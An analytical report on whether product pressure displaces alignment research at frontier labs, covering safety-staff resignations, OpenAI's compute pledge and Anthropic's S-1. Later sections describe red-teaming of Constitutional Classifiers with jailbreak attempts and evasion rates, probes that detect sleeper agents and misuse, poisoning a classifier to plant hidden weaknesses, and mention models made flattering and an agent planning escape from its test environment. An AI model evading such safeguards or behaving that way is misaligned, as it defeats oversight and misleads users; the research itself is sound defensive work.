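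Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and that he was not its head of safety and did not run its broader safeguards. This was a fair correction to some of the coverage, such as Elliott's LBC piece, which called him an "AI safety boss". But the correction concerned his job title, and he could have seen plenty of pressure without running all of Safeguards.

A dispute at OpenAI in the same week was more directly about authority, though it did not involve an alignment researcher. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce pornographic content. According to CNN, OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised.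 Outsiders can't tell who is right about the reason. If she did oppose the feature, as the Journal reported, then people who write the rules for users also argue against launches.

### Hitzig and Turner on what the companies were becoming

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI on Sharma's last day at Anthropic. She had spent two years at OpenAI guiding safety policies and helping shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT.

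Hitzig said people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She worried that a company selling ads based on those disclosures could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect, though she doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised to keep ads clearly separate from the chatbot's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her prediction that the first ads would probably follow this rule but later ones might not, because the company was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules."

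None of this shows that alignment research lost anything, and advertising might even help pay for it. But Hitzig also said that OpenAI was already optimising for how much people used ChatGPT and making it more flattering, despite internal warnings. If so, some staff saw a problem with the model's behaviour and the people in charge of the product overrode them. Alignment researchers study flattery, as Sharma did, so Hitzig's complaint about it is closer to Leike's complaint than her objection to advertising is.

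Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 over a Pentagon contract. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) describes the contract as allowing any lawful government use of Gemini, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes how he tried to get such restrictions added.

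Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee the use of the models, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it first, but Turner never heard back from the senior staff. Google signed the deal a few weeks later. Turner learned of it from a group chat, because the company hadn't announced it to its employees.

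Turner's essay is about authority. He doesn't claim that Google denied his research money, computing power or staff. He had an argument that outside lawyers praised, access to the chief executive, and colleagues who agreed with him, but by his account the contract included no binding concessions. He now thinks it is a mistake to rely on principled people being involved in decisions, and wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. His guess that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, never threatened to resign is less well supported. He reasons that such a threat would have won something, but Google might have signed anyway.

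Google DeepMind still lost an alignment researcher over the contract. Turner wrote that he couldn't do any more work once the company had signed it. Moving computing power back to the alignment team wouldn't have kept him. Decisions unrelated to the research budget can therefore reduce how much alignment research a lab does, if its researchers care about those decisions.

### How far to trust people who quit

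Researchers who are content with their employer don't usually write essays about it, and those who leave for more money have little reason to explain themselves in public. Six public resignations therefore aren't evidence of what share of safety staff are unhappy. This selection bias matters much less for a specific factual claim. Leike ran the team that he said was short of computing power, so he was in a position to know, even if he wasn't typical of OpenAI's staff.

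His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same week but did not publicly support the claim. Sutskever wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He had helped remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier, so his private opinion may have been less optimistic.

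Departing OpenAI employees also had financial reasons not to criticize the company. In May 2024, the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive repeated a rumor that everyone who left had to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI. Altman soon acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling former employees' equity, which he said OpenAI had never used. Later that month, the company said it would release most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. Even without such terms, former employees who own shares lose money if the company's reputation suffers. Both pressures make criticism rarer and milder, so the silence of others who left in early 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

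Joining a competitor, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic, creates the opposite incentive, because it gives a person some reason to think badly of their old employer. This can't explain much of the other testimony. Turner was unemployed when he wrote his essay, Sharma hoped to study poetry, and Brundage planned to work for a nonprofit.

Salib, a law professor, argued that the OpenAI resignations were informative because of what the researchers gave up. Someone who believes AI could be catastrophic, and who leaves the company with the best models and vast resources, loses perhaps the best chance to do something about it. In his view, they would do that only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work. He also pointed out that Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally well-paid jobs making models more capable, so they weren't just defending their positions.

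The point about their alternatives is a good answer to anyone who dismisses Leike as a manager whose department had become obsolete. The rest of the argument proves less than Salib thought. Leike was soon doing alignment research at Anthropic, which also trains frontier models, so he gave up less than it first appeared. Brundage's reasons also show that people who take the risks seriously can leave because they think they would be more useful outside.

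Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly, and estimated in August 2024 that nearly half the staff working on long-term risks had left, according to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage and Adler all doubted that companies under competitive pressure would give safety enough attention. But they had worked at OpenAI at the same time and presumably influenced one another. In his post, Brundage thanks Adler and Altman for comments on a draft.

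The accounts from other companies are more independent, but they concern other matters. Together, the six accounts support a fairly general claim that safety and ethics staff often lose when they oppose something the company badly wants to do. Of the six people, only Leike gives direct testimony about compute.

Staff who stay are the hardest group to hear from, and Turner's petition is a rare source of evidence about their views. Writing as TurnTrout in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he reports that more than 250 of the company's employees signed a request for Dean to fight for restrictions on the Pentagon deal. As far as anyone knows, most of them kept working there after signing this criticism of their employer. In a longer version of the piece, he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly, a caution that applies to resignation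 statements generally.

### Interviews with people still in the job

Academic interviewers can reach some of these quieter people because they choose participants for the work they do and don't publish their names. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked closely with product, policy or legal teams, and their work on responsible AI directly affected products that used machine learning. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

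The sample was planned but not random. Interviewees recommended other interviewees, so the group may have been like-minded. Of the 26 people interviewed, 21 were in the United States. The study can show what kinds of obstacles exist and how they work, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

Many of these people did responsible AI work on top of their regular jobs. Eleven of the 26 volunteered their time, and 14 worked on it as individuals instead of in a team. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to ship. Volunteers also had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews.

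Metrics were a large part of the problem. Interviewees most often said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. People in product teams had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or churn, the rate at which customers leave. Short development cycles pushed everyone towards goals that were quick to reach and easy to measure. Some interviewees adapted by arguing that it is much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

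Their influence often depended on rank. Several people said managers listened to them because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had noticed ethical concerns but struggled to communicate between the team and the managers who made the decisions. When Rakova and colleagues presented early findings at a workshop, several discussion groups recommended that people at many levels of a company be able to veto an AI system, and that other considerations not override the veto. Leike's case suggests that rank doesn't fully substitute for this power, since he was an executive and still couldn't get what he wanted.

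Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found ethics hard to express in the metrics those companies reward. They had little formal authority, so they had to rely on personal influence, and raising a problem could put their careers at risk. Ali and colleagues say this risk may be greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

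They also found that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and knowledge that ethics workers depended on. OpenAI's many restructurings plausibly had this effect, even where nobody lost a job. When Brundage left, for instance, he was arranging to transfer some of his team's projects to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had dissolved by February 2026. Any of those projects still running would have needed a third team in less than two years, and someone there willing to take them.

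More recent studies are somewhat more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry workers, published up to August 2025. Before 2023, a typical study described one or two enthusiasts improvising tests for bias, often after a public scandal. Later studies more often describe specialist jobs and regular procedures. At some companies, documenting a model's performance well now counts towards an employee's performance targets, which addresses one complaint Rakova and colleagues heard.

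In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, so a change in who agreed to talk can't explain differences in their answers. They thought that AI ethics had come to be treated as a more important issue. But Deng and colleagues found that training was still limited, employer support was uneven, and rapid changes to models made documentation hard to keep up to date.

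The review is limited by its evidence, which mostly consists of people describing their own workplaces. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them a good view of industry, but their employer has an interest in the subject.

### Whether the findings carry over to frontier labs

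These studies are mostly about people who worry about bias, privacy and explaining a model's decisions. Rakova and colleagues deliberately left out anyone whose role was solely research, which would have excluded many alignment researchers. They did their interviews three years before ChatGPT, and many of the interviewees' companies used AI but didn't train frontier models. Their interviewees have more in common with Anthropic's Safeguards staff, who work on features before launch, than with researchers who study whether a model hides its aims.

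Alignment researchers at frontier labs have some advantages that these people lacked. Alignment is their full-time job, and their chief executives say publicly that the problem could be catastrophic. One of Rakova's interviewees had to deal with colleagues asking "Whose job is this?", whereas nobody at Anthropic has to explain to a manager why alignment matters. But alignment researchers need a great deal of computing power, which the company could use to serve paying customers or train its next model. People who test hiring tools for bias rarely compete with the product for such an expensive resource.

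The studies make it less likely that trust-and-safety work is the main thing displacing alignment research. If it were, we would expect staff who work on the safety of current products to be fairly comfortable, but the people whose work was closest to products complained of short deadlines, unsuitable metrics and little authority. Brundage's remarks on corner-cutting and the dispute over Beiermeister's firing also support this conclusion. Product launches seem to displace alignment research more, because they leave fewer resources for any safety work that a product can ship without.

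Metrics may hurt alignment researchers more than they hurt anyone Rakova interviewed, because progress on misalignment is so hard to measure. A researcher might spend six months looking for hidden aims in a model and find nothing, and neither the researcher nor the manager would know whether the model was safe or the method had failed. If the manager has to divide computing power between that project and a classifier that a product needs next month, the classifier would be much easier to justify.

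## Compute, staff and publications in numbers

Jan Leike wrote that his team at OpenAI had been short of compute, but he gave no figures and didn't say who had received the compute instead. There are few published numbers on either point, and most concern OpenAI, partly because it made a numerical promise in 2023 that outsiders could later hold it to.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years, for work on aligning superintelligence. The pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, and it was for a kind of work rather than a particular team, though people often remember it as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute for the Superalignment team.

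OpenAI's commitment of 20% of its compute to alignment applied only to compute it had secured by July 2023, so later purchases didn't add to it. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 chips by then and was using 1,000 by 2027, reserving 20 chips for alignment throughout would amount to only 2% of its chips in 2027.

OpenAI's promise of compute was looser because it was for work on superintelligence alignment rather than for a particular team. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it could have kept the promise by giving the compute to others working on the problem.

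The company had a good reason to make compute the centre of the promise, because much of the team's work would need a lot of it. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it on "vast amounts of compute". Along the way, it would use AI systems to help people judge work that is hard to evaluate, and train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods detected them.

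OpenAI didn't specify a schedule for giving the team the computing power it had promised. A source familiar with the team said in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) that nobody had told its members whether the company meant 20% each year for four years or 5% each year. The company could also have given the team 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

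### The refused requests

Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources all said that Superalignment never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise covered four years, ending in July 2027, and the team lasted only about ten months. If the company meant 5% a year, a team with far less than 20% could have been on schedule.

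OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests, even though the team's total compute was far below the share it had been promised. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

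A refused request for compute is close to direct evidence that alignment researchers wanted to run experiments and couldn't. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. But refusals don't show how OpenAI used the chips instead. It might have used them to serve ChatGPT's customers, to train its next model or for other research, and only the first is clearly product work.

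Office politics could also explain part of the shortage. Five of the sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman came back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the majority is right, the team may have lost compute to other teams, whether or not they were building products, because it had no powerful advocate.

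Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so readers can't tell how many of them belonged to Leike's team. William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, did speak publicly. In written testimony to the Senate, Saunders (2024) said that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He described a broader problem than a shortage of chips, but he may have been one of Kahn's sources, so his testimony isn't necessarily a separate confirmation.

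### How the promise came to cover all safety work

In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". The original promise was narrower than their question implied. It covered only computing resources secured by July 2023, and was for superintelligence alignment, a much smaller field than AI safety.

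OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman said much the same in a post on 1 August, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. His post refers to "at least 20% of the computing resources" without mentioning when OpenAI had secured them. News coverage also omitted this detail, which made the commitment sound larger. NDTV, for example, reported that OpenAI would allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years.

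| Statement | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date, over four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| OpenAI's reply, summer 2024 | Compute it "had secured" by July 2023, over several years | Safety efforts across the company |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the entire company |

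OpenAI was right that it had never promised the compute to a single team. Its claim about what it had "always intended" is much harder to accept, because the 2023 announcement described work on ChatGPT's safety and on misuse as additional to the new effort. Readers had no reason to think that this work would count towards the 20%.

The change matters because "safety efforts" could include running the filters on a product. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in a year and has promised 20 of them to superintelligence alignment, which means experiments on controlling very capable models. If the promise covered safety efforts of any kind, the company could meet it without doing any alignment research, by using 15 units to filter customers' conversations, 3 to train models to refuse harmful requests and 2 to test whether models can help with weapons.

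The wider promise also gets easier to keep as the product grows. Filters process more text when customers send more messages, so a company whose traffic doubled would roughly double its filtering compute without deciding to do more for safety. It could cut alignment research in the same year and still report that its safety compute had risen.

OpenAI may not count filters this way. Its reply to the senators introduced the commitment as a way to further its "safety research agenda", and running a finished filter isn't research. But Altman's post didn't limit the commitment to research, and neither statement defined a safety effort. Checking the promise in July 2027 will require that definition and a figure for how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

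### Sixteen percent of a launch

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the share of total compute devoted to "safety reasoning" had been as high as 16% in some recent launches. In October 2025 the company released two moderation models that anyone can download, based on its internal tool, Safety Reasoner.

That share is so large because Safety Reasoner generates a chain of reasoning before each verdict, which takes more time and compute than a conventional classifier needs. A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy behind the labels. Safety Reasoner takes the written policy as input and reasons about how it applies to the content, so staff can change the policy without retraining the tool. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

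OpenAI limits the compute Safety Reasoner uses by running it selectively. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they find. For the video generator Sora 2, it checks the output in steps so that it can block an unsafe video in real time. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a relatively large amount of compute for this checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

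The 16% and 20% figures measure different things. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of all the compute it had secured by a certain date. The 16% for safety reasoning seems to be a share of the compute used for a particular launch, and it is the top of a range for which OpenAI gave neither an average nor a minimum. If a launch uses 10 of a company's 100 units of compute, safety reasoning at 16% takes 1.6 units, or 1.6% of the company's total.

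Running a filter is also part of serving a product, whereas the promise was about research. A company needs serving compute whenever customers send messages, including during sudden peaks, while researchers typically need a block of chips for long enough to finish an experiment. The two uses can compete because the same chips can often do either job, but compute saved in one doesn't automatically become available to the other.

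If OpenAI stopped using Safety Reasoner on a product, the obvious use for the freed 1.6 units would be to answer more customers or answer them faster, since they were already part of the launch. Alignment researchers would gain only if someone moved the chips back to research and then chose alignment over other projects. But if a launch's filters needed more compute than expected, OpenAI could take chips from researchers, and the filters would then be crowding out research. OpenAI's figure is compatible with both cases.

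It shows that safeguards can take substantial compute to run, as Anthropic's classifiers also do to some degree. A team that wants a more careful filter may therefore have to argue with product managers about compute, much as Leike's team had to argue with research managers.

### Kokotajlo's count of departures

Crowding out might be visible in staff numbers even if it isn't in compute figures. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left, a loss of around 47%, mostly within a few months. He thought people had been "individually giving up" as the company moved towards products.

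Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for about two years and still had friends there, so he was well placed to make a count. But his count was informal, he made it after leaving the company, and he defined the group himself. He was following a set of people over time, so his figure of 16 wouldn't necessarily include newly hired alignment researchers.

His count could also understate the loss. Some who stayed had moved to other teams, where he said they could work on similar projects. Someone who went from working on alignment all week to one day a week would still count as one of the 16.

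Kokotajlo's figure is hard to reconcile with Kahn's report that Superalignment still had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it in May and reassigned them. If all 25 were in the group Kokotajlo counted, at least nine left in about three months. That is possible, given the number of resignations, but the two men may have used different criteria for whom to count.

A headcount has to assign each person to either trust and safety or alignment, but the boundary is unclear. Goldman's 2024 story about an exodus of OpenAI staff concerned with long-term risk lists Todor Markov, who had done some of the company's most practical trust-and-safety research and was lead author of its 2022 paper on its content moderation classifier. The story also lists John Schulman, who said that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he left.

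Kokotajlo gave no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 47% is unusually high. If OpenAI had lost 10% of its other researchers over the same months, the departures would suggest a cause specific to AGI safety. If it had lost 40%, the difference would be small, and the turmoil after Altman's firing or better offers elsewhere might explain the departures.

Zico Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff in 2026 can't show whether OpenAI rebuilt the group, because it has no breakdown by team.

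### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement with detailed accounts that a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September and $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's main expenses for the same six months were $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. None of these categories isolates safety spending, because they group costs by what the company bought. The personnel total includes the salaries of both alignment researchers and accountants, and the computing total includes both misalignment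 experiments and customers' coding sessions.

Anthropic spent almost three times as much on compute as on people. One percent of its compute bill was about $90 million, roughly what 150 employees cost over the same period if the personnel bill is divided by September's headcount. A lab could therefore keep every alignment researcher and still cut alignment research severely by giving them fewer chips. Staff counts like Kokotajlo's would not show such a cut.

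The accounts also complicate the argument that products help alignment research by paying for it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Yet Franzen reports that the company had at times wanted more compute than cloud providers were willing to supply. A lab in that position can afford more compute but can't get it quickly, so a successful product may take chips from researchers for months before its revenue buys new ones. The revenue should still help in the longer run.

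In the filing, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers that its trust-and-safety work later found to be violating its usage policies, Nolan reports. That share of first-half revenue would be about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for those months was $693 million, so without these customers the loss could have more than doubled, not counting the savings from no longer serving them. Enforcing the rules loses sales as well as taking staff time, which supports the impression from the interview studies that people who police a product also compete with its commercial goals.

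Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has a legal duty to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty doesn't set a minimum for safety compute, so directors could believe they were meeting it whether safety work received 2% or 20% of compute.

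A prospectus is also a poor guide to what a company will do, because it is written for investors and lawyers. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety" and would not slow frontier development on its own. About a month later, the company announced that it was delaying the training of its next model.

### What a count of papers would measure

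Publication counts cover only work that a lab completed and chose to release. They are a tempting substitute for compute and staff records because outsiders can count papers without a company's permission. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. A count would include that paper but not the larger experiments that the team couldn't run.

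Labs can also change what they allow staff to publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could appear. Miles Brundage made a similar complaint. If a lab published 20 alignment papers one year and 10 the next, its researchers might have lost half their compute, or they might have done just as much work and published less of it. Papers also appear months after the experiments, so a shortage in spring might not reduce the count until winter.

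Papers are hard to sort into misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches its reasoning models the company's safety policies so that they can reason about what is safe. Much of that is refusal training, but someone searching titles for "alignment" would count it as alignment research. Mrinank Sharma's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude would be hard to classify even after a close reading.

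Some research belongs in both categories. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. If a lab's papers shifted from theories of superintelligence to training methods like these, a strict classification would show a decline in alignment research, though the researchers might say they had found a better way to do it.

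A sudden change in the number of papers would be worth investigating, especially after a reorganisation. But it would be weak evidence of crowding out until someone had ruled out a change in publication rules.

### Records that could settle the question

The most useful data would be a quarterly account of how much compute a lab used for alignment research, building safeguards, running them, training models and serving customers. The lab would have to use the same definitions every quarter. OpenAI's 20% promise went wrong on this point because nobody agreed what counted toward the 20% or over what period.

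Totals alone could still mislead. Suppose a lab gave alignment research 5 of its 100 units of compute in one year and 20 of its 1,000 units three years later. The share would have fallen from 5% to 2%, which would partly reflect the company's priorities, but the researchers would have four times as much compute and could run bigger experiments. Whether 20 units was enough would depend on how much harder the models had become to study.

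A record of compute requests would be better evidence of cause and effect. Labs that allocate compute the way OpenAI did in 2024 probably have one, because somebody has to approve or reject each request. If rejections of alignment projects became more common in the weeks before product launches, and the chips went to those launches, that would be strong evidence that products take compute from alignment research. If rejections were just as common in other weeks, or the chips mostly went to training the next model, that explanation would be much weaker. The record would also need to separate chips that ran filters from chips that answered customers, to show whether alignment research was losing compute to trust and safety or to the product itself.

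For staff, a lab could report what people spent most of their time on, along with new hires, departures and transfers in both directions. Transfers matter because a researcher who spends the six weeks before every launch on product tests would not count as a departure. Anthropic reassigned product engineers to safety work in 2026, which would count as a transfer in the other direction.

Companies keep much of this private because competitors could use a detailed compute budget to estimate how large the next model might be. They could let an outside auditor see the records and publish only the changes in each share. OpenAI already has assessors working on its premises, but checking the 20% promise would require access to its compute records as well as its models.

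## Experiments on tools that both kinds of team use

Since 2024, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have tested several times whether tools built against misuse also help against misalignment. Monitoring tools and training methods were often useful for both, but none of them can yet establish how a model behaves when people can't check its work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team built Constitutional Classifiers to keep customers from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one that checks the user's message and one that checks the model's answer. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. A jailbreak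 that works only occasionally is much less useful, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

The researchers start with a constitution that lists forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A version of Claude without refusal training writes questions on these subjects and answers them. The researchers use models to translate and rephrase the examples, mix in harmless material from contractors, and train two classifiers on the resulting data. OpenAI's moderation researchers followed much the same steps in 2022, from policy to labels to classifier, but relied far more on people to label the text.

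Customers expect to see the answer appear as the model writes it, so the output filter can't wait for the whole answer. After each token, the filter estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made it answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

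The researchers then added many more examples of harmless questions, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers, this time with a constitution about chemical weapons. When Claude relied on its refusal training alone, 86% of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

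The 86% figure makes refusal training look worse than it would against a typical attacker, because the researchers had discarded attempts that failed even on a model without safety training. They also tested a random sample of the attempts people had made on the prototype. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against one with refusal training, and 0.5% against one with refusal training and both classifiers. On both sets, the classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than refusal training did.

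Alignment researchers helped build this product safeguard. Jan Leike, for example, is an author of both the 2025 paper and its 2026 successor. The team did the work to meet Anthropic's commitments on misuse under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company had to solve this problem before it could sell more capable models.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a lab could adapt the classifiers to misalignment by rewriting the constitution, but didn't test this. The approach should work for conduct visible in the text, such as an agent writing out a plan to escape its test environment. A rule against false reports would be much harder to enforce from the text alone.

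### A filter for a fraction of the cost

Adding almost a quarter to the compute used by every conversation is a lot for a company short of chips. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system to use less compute and be harder to defeat. They replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. They also arranged the checks in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and one that needs more checks only what the first one flags. They used a probe for the first check.

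A probe costs very little because it reuses work the main model has already done. To produce each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. If $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are weights learned from labelled exchanges, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the score (before applying $\sigma$) over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't make a harmless answer look dangerous. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need roughly 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

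In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores conversations without affecting them. Testers also attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The table compares the system with the researchers' rebuilt versions of the earlier designs.

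| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

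The clearest result is the saving in compute. If the older design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add less than 1%. Most of the drop in refusals didn't come from the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

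Testers found too few serious vulnerabilities to rank the newer designs. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier.

Both kinds of staff at Anthropic also worked together on a method for monitoring Claude's use of computers by summarising its activity in stages. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) lists Jacob Klein, who came from trust-and-safety work at Google and Coinbase, as a co-author alongside Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez, who worked on the classifiers. Constitutional Classifiers have since become a subject of alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether someone who tampered with a classifier's training data could plant a hidden weakness that testers would miss.

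### Probes as misuse monitors for Gemini

Researchers first used probes to study models, and later to detect misuse by users. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 as a way to find out what information a model's internal state contains. In April 2024 Anthropic's alignment researchers showed that simple probes could detect when sleeper agents, models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour, were about to misbehave. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used probes to detect when people ask Google's model for help with cyberattacks. Their co-authors include Rohin Shah, a leader of Google DeepMind's alignment research.

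Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers therefore used attack requests chosen by security experts and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They recorded the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at a middle layer for each request and trained probes on those activations to tell the two groups apart.

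The researchers' main problem was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a probe that averages its score over an entire codebase can miss a single malicious request. A simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The researchers' preferred design, which computes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed 3%, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

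On short prompts, the preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of legitimate security questions, and it missed 8.6% of attacks. When the researchers set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

By this weighted measure, the probe had an error of 2.64%, against 2.04% when Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each prompt, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. The best arrangement used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

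Neither method was reliable against requests rewritten to avoid detection. The probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Engineers from a separate group at Google, Gemini Introspection, have put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is a clear case of a method from the study of models' internals becoming part of a product's defences against criminals.

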